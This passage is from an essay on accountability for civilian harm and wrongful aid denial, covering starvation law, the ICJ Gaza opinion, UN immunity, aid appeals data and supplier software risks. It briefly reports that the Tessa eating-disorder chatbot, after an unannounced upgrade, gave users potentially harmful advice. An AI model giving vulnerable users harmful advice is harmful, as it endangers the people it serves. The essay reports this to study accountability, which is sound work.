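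Records would help with every route to accountability. A useful record would include what the reviewer saw, the age of the data, the other sources consulted, the time spent, the expected deaths and the reason for accepting them. The military can keep such records secret, so investigators outside the chain of command need access to a copy that nobody in the unit can alter. Even complete records cannot turn negligence into a crime, but they could show whether an officer knew of the risk, which is the weakest point in the finding about Minab.

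For families, compensation may matter more than a conviction. The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would pay for civilian harm in war whether or not the attack was lawful. That would cover Ana's case, in which she did everything right, a family was still killed, and no prosecution can help. It would also give governments a financial reason to measure their programs' errors. A rich state might pay and carry on attacking, so the scheme would have to exist alongside criminal law. The states that attack most often would also have to join, and several of them have so far stayed out of both the protocol and the court.

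## Who answers for a wrongful denial of aid

The rules on attacks place a duty on whoever approves a target, but when a family is wrongly denied food, the law that applies depends on who denied it. A warring party that blocks relief may break treaties or the customary law that binds every side. A UN agency that leaves out a needy household generally has immunity in court. A company whose scanner or database fails has a contract with the agency but not with the family.

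### What warring parties owe civilians

Under customary law, every party to a conflict must let impartial relief reach civilians in need quickly and without obstruction, though it keeps a limited right of control, such as searching trucks. The treaty rules are less consistent. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 requires free passage of medical supplies for all civilians, but of food only for children under 15, pregnant women and new mothers. Additional Protocol I extends the duty to relief for any civilian population that lacks essentials, if the states concerned agree. Additional Protocol II has a shorter rule for civil wars. Many lawyers think a state may not refuse its agreement arbitrarily, but what counts as arbitrary is open to dispute.

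An occupying power owes more, because it controls the territory. It must provide food and medicine to the fullest extent of its means. If the population still goes short, it must agree to relief from other states or impartial organisations and help them deliver it.

The International Court of Justice applied these rules to Gaza in October 2025, in an opinion requested by the UN General Assembly. *Obligations of Israel in relation to the Presence and Activities* (2025) treats Israel as an occupying power in Gaza, with duties that grew as its control increased. The judges found that Gaza's people lacked adequate supplies. By ten votes to one, they held that Israel must agree to and facilitate relief, including from UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees.

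Israel argued that UNRWA was not impartial because Hamas had infiltrated it. The ICJ answered that impartiality must be judged objectively, not by the occupier's perception, and found no evidence that UNRWA had discriminated in distributing aid. The UN had dismissed nine UNRWA staff over possible involvement in the 7 October 2023 attack, but the agency employs more than 17,000 people in the occupied territory. An occupier may in principle choose which impartial organisations to work with, provided that people get enough supplies. But Israel had no replacement for UNRWA for about ten weeks in the spring of 2025, and the judges thought that the private aid sites it later allowed had not significantly improved the situation.

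The court also held that a state can limit relief on security grounds only where a specific rule allows it, and may never suspend all humanitarian work in occupied territory on those grounds. It held too that the state must use all the means it has to see that aid reaches people in a "regular, fair and non-discriminatory manner". The convention lets the occupier search consignments and satisfy itself that they will go to people in need, but it contains no comparable right to vet each person who collects flour. A government could argue that it has to check recipients to know where the flour ends up. That is plausible for a trader who takes ten tonnes, but much less plausible for a family collecting one parcel.

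The opinion is not legally binding, and Israel quickly rejected it, as JusticeInfo's *ICJ orders Israel to allow aid into Gaza* reported. The treaty duties described in the opinion still bind Israel. The judges also unanimously reminded Israel that it must not use starvation as a method of warfare. They did not rule on whether it had done so, because the General Assembly had asked only what Israel's obligations were.

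### Starvation as a war crime

The International Criminal Court's statute makes it a crime to intentionally use starvation of civilians as a method of warfare by depriving them of things they need to survive. This includes wilfully impeding relief. A prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone died. The crime originally covered only international conflicts, but a 2019 amendment extends it to civil wars for states that accept the amendment.

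Intent is the difficult element, because the law can be read narrowly, to require that the accused wanted civilians to starve, or more broadly, to require only that the accused knew they would starve in the ordinary course of events. A general who besieges a town to starve out its garrison, knowing that the civilians will run out of food first, might be guilty only on the broader reading. In November 2024 the court's judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, on charges that include starvation. Israel rejects the charges, and a warrant requires only reasonable grounds to believe them.

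A claim that a state failed to facilitate relief is easier to prove because it doesn't require showing that an official intended people to go hungry.

### Can a formula be evidence of intent?

A formula may be evidence of what officials knew and intended. Israel's Red Lines study, which calculated in 2008 how much food Gaza needed, could help either side in court. The study was meant to find an amount that would prevent malnutrition, which counts against a plan to starve anyone. But officials who have calculated a minimum and then let in less cannot claim they didn't know it was too little.

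Suppose a ministry calculates that a territory needs 89 truckloads of food a day, then admits 45 a day for three months while its own staff report empty shops. The calculation would be strong evidence that the ministry knew people would go hungry. It would be weaker evidence that hunger was the purpose, because fighting on the road or a shortage of drivers might explain the gap. The order that set the number at 45 would be better evidence of purpose.

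Intent is harder to infer from a screening rule. In the earlier example, face recognition at a food site flagged about 50 innocent people a day. Choosing that setting to catch suspects does not mean officials intended to starve those 50 people. Their conduct is harder to defend if they receive the daily count and still refuse a simple remedy, such as letting a relative collect the parcel.

A court could also ask whether the rule fits its stated purpose. Removing one share from the family's parcel would keep food from a suspect without turning away his whole family. The government might answer that he would then eat his children's share. So the rule alone proves little, and a court would have to consider it alongside what officials said and did.

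Israel gave more than one reason for stopping all supplies in March 2025, and they suggest different things about intent. One was that Hamas was stealing aid, which is a reason to search and guard convoys. Another was to press Hamas to release its hostages, and stopping an entire population's food to put pressure on an enemy comes much closer to using hunger as a method of war. Israel told the ICJ that it had made "extraordinary efforts" to get aid in since May, and blamed Hamas for diverting it and the UN for refusing military escorts. To convict an individual official, a prosecutor would need to show what that official believed civilians would have to eat while supplies were stopped. An official could argue that they had good reason to believe existing stocks would last, but that defence would not be available to someone who had read the hunger reports.

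### Why a refugee can seldom sue an aid agency

A 1946 convention, joined by 162 states, gives the UN "immunity from every form of legal process" unless the UN expressly waives it. UNHCR and WFP share this immunity. Their officials are also immune for their official acts, but the Secretary-General must waive an official's immunity if it would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests.

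The World Food Programme (WFP) is immune from suit in national courts for good reason. Without that immunity, a government might use its own courts to seize WFP's trucks or demand its register of recipients, which could expose families' data to the army. But the immunity also prevents families from suing WFP when it wrongly denies them aid.

The same convention requires the UN to provide another way of settling private disputes, but courts have not made immunity depend on it. Scientists traced the cholera epidemic that began in Haiti in 2010 to UN peacekeepers. The UN refused to consider the victims' claims for compensation, and in 2016 an American appeals court still upheld its immunity.

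Even without immunity, most claims would fail because no law entitles a household to a particular ration from an agency. UNHCR's *Cash Eligibility and Selection*, a set of messages for refugees, says the two agencies provide cash "based on available funding". In Jordan, UNHCR's message to people it refused was that it understood they were in need but had selected others who were more vulnerable. Private charities hand out much of the UN's food and lack its general immunity, but a family suing one would face the same problem.

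Human rights treaties recognise a right to food, but they bind states. A refugee family might have a better case against a host government that forbids it to work, though the family might be afraid to bring one.

A claim to fair treatment is more promising than a claim to food. A household could accept that the agency has only 300 rations and still insist on being assessed with correct data and under the same rules as its neighbours. National courts regularly hear such complaints about welfare benefits. In humanitarian aid, the nearest equivalent is an appeal to the agency itself.

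### One household's appeal

The family from the earlier example lost its ration because its entry still included the wages of a son who had left a year before. UNHCR and WFP's *Technical Brief on UNHCR-WFP Joint Appeals Processes for Targeted Assistance* (2024) sets out how such a case should proceed:

1. A text message tells the family that it is in a lower category. The mother goes to a help desk, where a clerk records her appeal and advises her to report her son's departure at the nearest registration site.
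2. She goes to the site herself, and UNHCR or government staff there correct the entry. If her appeal concerned an illness or disability, the agencies would refer it to a caseworker instead, who might visit.
3. Staff apply the same criteria to the corrected entry, and the family now qualifies.
4. Both agencies approve the change.
5. The family joins the next distribution at the higher ration.

The agencies aim to answer appeals within one month, and within two at most. If distributions are monthly, the family could wait almost three months for food. The brief therefore advises agencies to hear appeals before any cut takes effect. If there isn't time, it advises them to consider delaying the cut for households still waiting for an answer.

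A family's data may be correct and the family may still be starving, for example because the father has debts that the criteria ignore. An appeal will normally fail, because staff check only whether the data is correct. UNHCR and WFP want appeals to find such families too, but their joint targeting team knew of no operation that used home visits to reassess them as part of a joint appeals process. The agencies fear that a large share of refused households would ask for a visit, so they suggest that field staff and community representatives nominate households instead. This limits the workload, but a family that the representatives dislike may never get a visit.

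Some people who go without aid have no decision to appeal. UNHCR's *Communications, feedback and appeals* (2024) defines an appeal as a household's request to have its eligibility reassessed. A woman whose husband sells the ration cannot use this process, because her household is already on the list. SSHAP's *Food assistance prioritisation in refugee settlements in Uganda and its impacts* makes the related criticism that measuring need by household can miss the household's most vulnerable member.

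A family that wins its appeal may still not get food. The agencies recommend a reserve fund for successful appeals, but when it runs out they may put families on a waiting list. Managers also see how much the successful appeals will cost before they approve the changes. They need that information to plan, but it gives the people who decide appeals a reason to want fewer to succeed.

### How often appeals succeed

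Few agencies publish the results of appeals. UNHCR and WFP's *Technical Brief on UNHCR-WFP Joint Appeals Processes* (2024), a companion document of country examples, gives figures for three operations. Its percentages cover only households that the agencies had not placed in the most vulnerable category.

| | Uganda, 2022 | Rwanda, 2021 | Mauritania, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals received | 27,039 in four months | 1,926 in six months | 3,435 in three weeks |
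| Households that appealed | 23% | 16% | 41% |
| Appeals that succeeded | not given | 71% | 60% |
| Households that moved up a category | not given | 11% | 25% |
| Start of appeals | with the first reduced distributions | with the first reduced distributions | before them |

These success rates are high for a process that mostly corrects records. In Mauritania, about 2,060 households moved up, so at least a quarter of those outside the top category had an entry that was wrong or out of date. But the figures do not measure how many needy people the agencies left out. Some successful households already received a partial ration, and success meant meeting the agencies' criteria, whatever the family's need. The figures also omit families who never heard about the appeals or could not reach a desk. In Rwanda, some appeals arose from mistakes in the first distribution lists, so the rate there is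 a poor guide to later rounds.

In Uganda, UNHCR and WFP were short of staff to handle appeals. They expected a caseworker to handle 80 to 100 appeals a month, and they recruited about 50 temporary staff. Even if all 50 had worked only on appeals, they would have needed between five and seven months to handle 27,039 of them. Permanent caseworkers helped, but the temporary staff also had other duties. The agencies acknowledge "major challenges", which they attribute to late recruitment and unpredictable funding.

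### When the supplier's system fails

An agency may not know that its software has changed. *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI* (Coppi, 2026), a study for the digital rights group Access Now, draws on 70 interviews in the aid sector and beyond. It finds that algorithmic features mostly arrive through updates and add-ons to products that agencies already own. Agencies buy largely on price and inspect software once, on delivery, as if it were a fixed object like a tent.

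Several interviewees described the checks on suppliers as box-ticking, with each party trusting the other to have assessed the risks. Nobody was ultimately responsible for verifying that an assessment existed or was any good. Even large agencies felt uneasy about upgrades that went beyond the original purchase, often because of contract terms and non-disclosure agreements.

Coppi's clearest example of disputed blame comes from outside humanitarian aid. An American charity for people with eating disorders used a chatbot called Tessa, which gave only answers written in advance. The supplier, Cass, upgraded Tessa to generate its own answers, and it began giving users potentially harmful advice. Cass said its contract allowed the upgrade. The charity said that nobody had told it about the upgrade and that it would not have agreed.

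The same thing could happen at a food site. In the earlier example of fingerprint checks, a strict match threshold rejected 150 more registered people a day than a looser one. If an update tightened the threshold without notice, 150 more people would go home without food each day until someone found the cause. A contract could prevent much of this by requiring notice of every change and a trial on past records before the change takes effect.

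The agency could seek damages under such a contract, but the family usually could not, because it never signed one. To sue the company without a contract, the family would have to persuade a court that the company owed a duty to people it had never dealt with. The family would also need evidence, but UN documents are immune from seizure.

Coppi's interviews do not show how often suppliers cause anyone to lose aid. Most of the AI systems in the study were pilots or had a marginal role, with biometrics the main exception. Staff are taking up AI faster than their employers. In one survey of 2,500 aid workers that Coppi cites, 93 percent had tried AI tools, but only 8 percent of organisations had integrated them. If a caseworker pastes an appeal into a free chatbot and the summary omits a disabled child, the agency has no contract with the chatbot's supplier to consult.

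In *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence*, Vinck and Pham (2026), of the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative, argue that before deploying a system, agencies should settle who controls the data and who can obtain a remedy. They want local organisations to have a real say in which model an agency buys and how much risk it accepts, since a consultation workshop changes little if others make those decisions. They would bar AI from determining access to aid unless people have a meaningful appeal and a human can reverse the result. Reviewers would need records of the system's inputs and outputs.

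Those conditions are sound and should not be limited to AI, because a printed list produced by a simple formula can be just as hard to challenge. The proposal is weaker on enforcement. Vinck and Pham call for "enforceable legal obligations" on how agencies keep, delete and protect data, but they name no body that could enforce them against an organisation with immunity.

### Remedies and the agencies' objections

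Telling a refused household which entry and which criterion led to the refusal would take little effort. Agencies object that people would learn what to claim. In Uganda and Mauritania they published only a summary of the criteria, because the scoring was complex and they feared fraud. In Rwanda and Niger they disclosed everything. Rwanda had the lowest share of appeals of the three countries with figures, which fits the agencies' view that people who know the rules can judge whether an appeal is worthwhile. This evidence is weak, because Uganda was cutting rations for lack of money, which tends to produce more appeals. Disclosure is safest for criteria that a visitor can check, such as the number of children, and riskier for income that people can hide. Recipients also need to know how much they are entitled to. Ground Truth Solutions' *Qualitative perception monitoring* (2019) cites a survey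 at a site in the Democratic Republic of Congo in which 69 percent of 153 cash recipients said they had not been told how much they would get.

Security is a better reason for silence when an armed force screens recipients, but it does not justify leaving the family without food, because another adult can collect the parcel without learning who is on the force's list.

A starving household also needs someone who can restore its ration the same day. Requiring two agencies to approve a permanent change of category is a reasonable safeguard, but it is too slow for an emergency. People may try to bribe or threaten an officer who can give out food on the spot. An agency could limit the risk by letting each officer give out, say, ten emergency rations a month and having a colleague check every one afterwards. A few would go to the wrong people, and the agency would lose one month's food each time.

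Provisional rations for everyone who appeals cost more. If the agency that cut its list from 400 households to 300 saw appeals at Mauritania's rates, 41 of the 100 dropped households would appeal and about 25 would succeed. Feeding all 41 while they waited would mean sharing 300 rations among 341 households, or 88 percent of a ration each. But if appealing brings food, all 100 have a reason to appeal, and if they all did, each household would get 75 percent of a ration. Hearing appeals before the cut avoids most of this, as long as the donor gives enough notice. Without that notice, the agency could limit provisional rations to families who point to a specific error that staff can check.

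Measuring error rates takes less work than agencies' objections might suggest. By visiting a random sample of 400 refused households, an agency could estimate the share in serious need to within about five percentage points. At Uganda's pace of four or five cases a day, the visits would take 80 to 100 days of work, or a month for five caseworkers. Managers may fear that donors will punish an agency for publishing a bad figure while its competitors publish none. Donors could remove that fear by requiring the same figure from every agency they fund.

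Audits already take a lot of staff time. Coppi notes that even the smallest charities may undergo dozens a year, and that this pressure has shifted their record-keeping towards reporting to donors. Auditors could add a sample of refusals and a log of software changes to their existing checks on spending. They could work in the agency's office on files without names, which would address much of the security objection. But an auditor who can only advise may change little. WFP, for example, renewed its Palantir contract despite criticism from its own audit.

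A complaints panel outside the agency's management would come closer to a court, and the UN could create one without giving up its immunity. The World Bank has had such a panel since 1993. Its Inspection Panel hears complaints from people who say a Bank project has harmed them, but it cannot award compensation. A panel for food aid would need at least the power to order a temporary ration, because a family without food cannot wait for an investigation to end.
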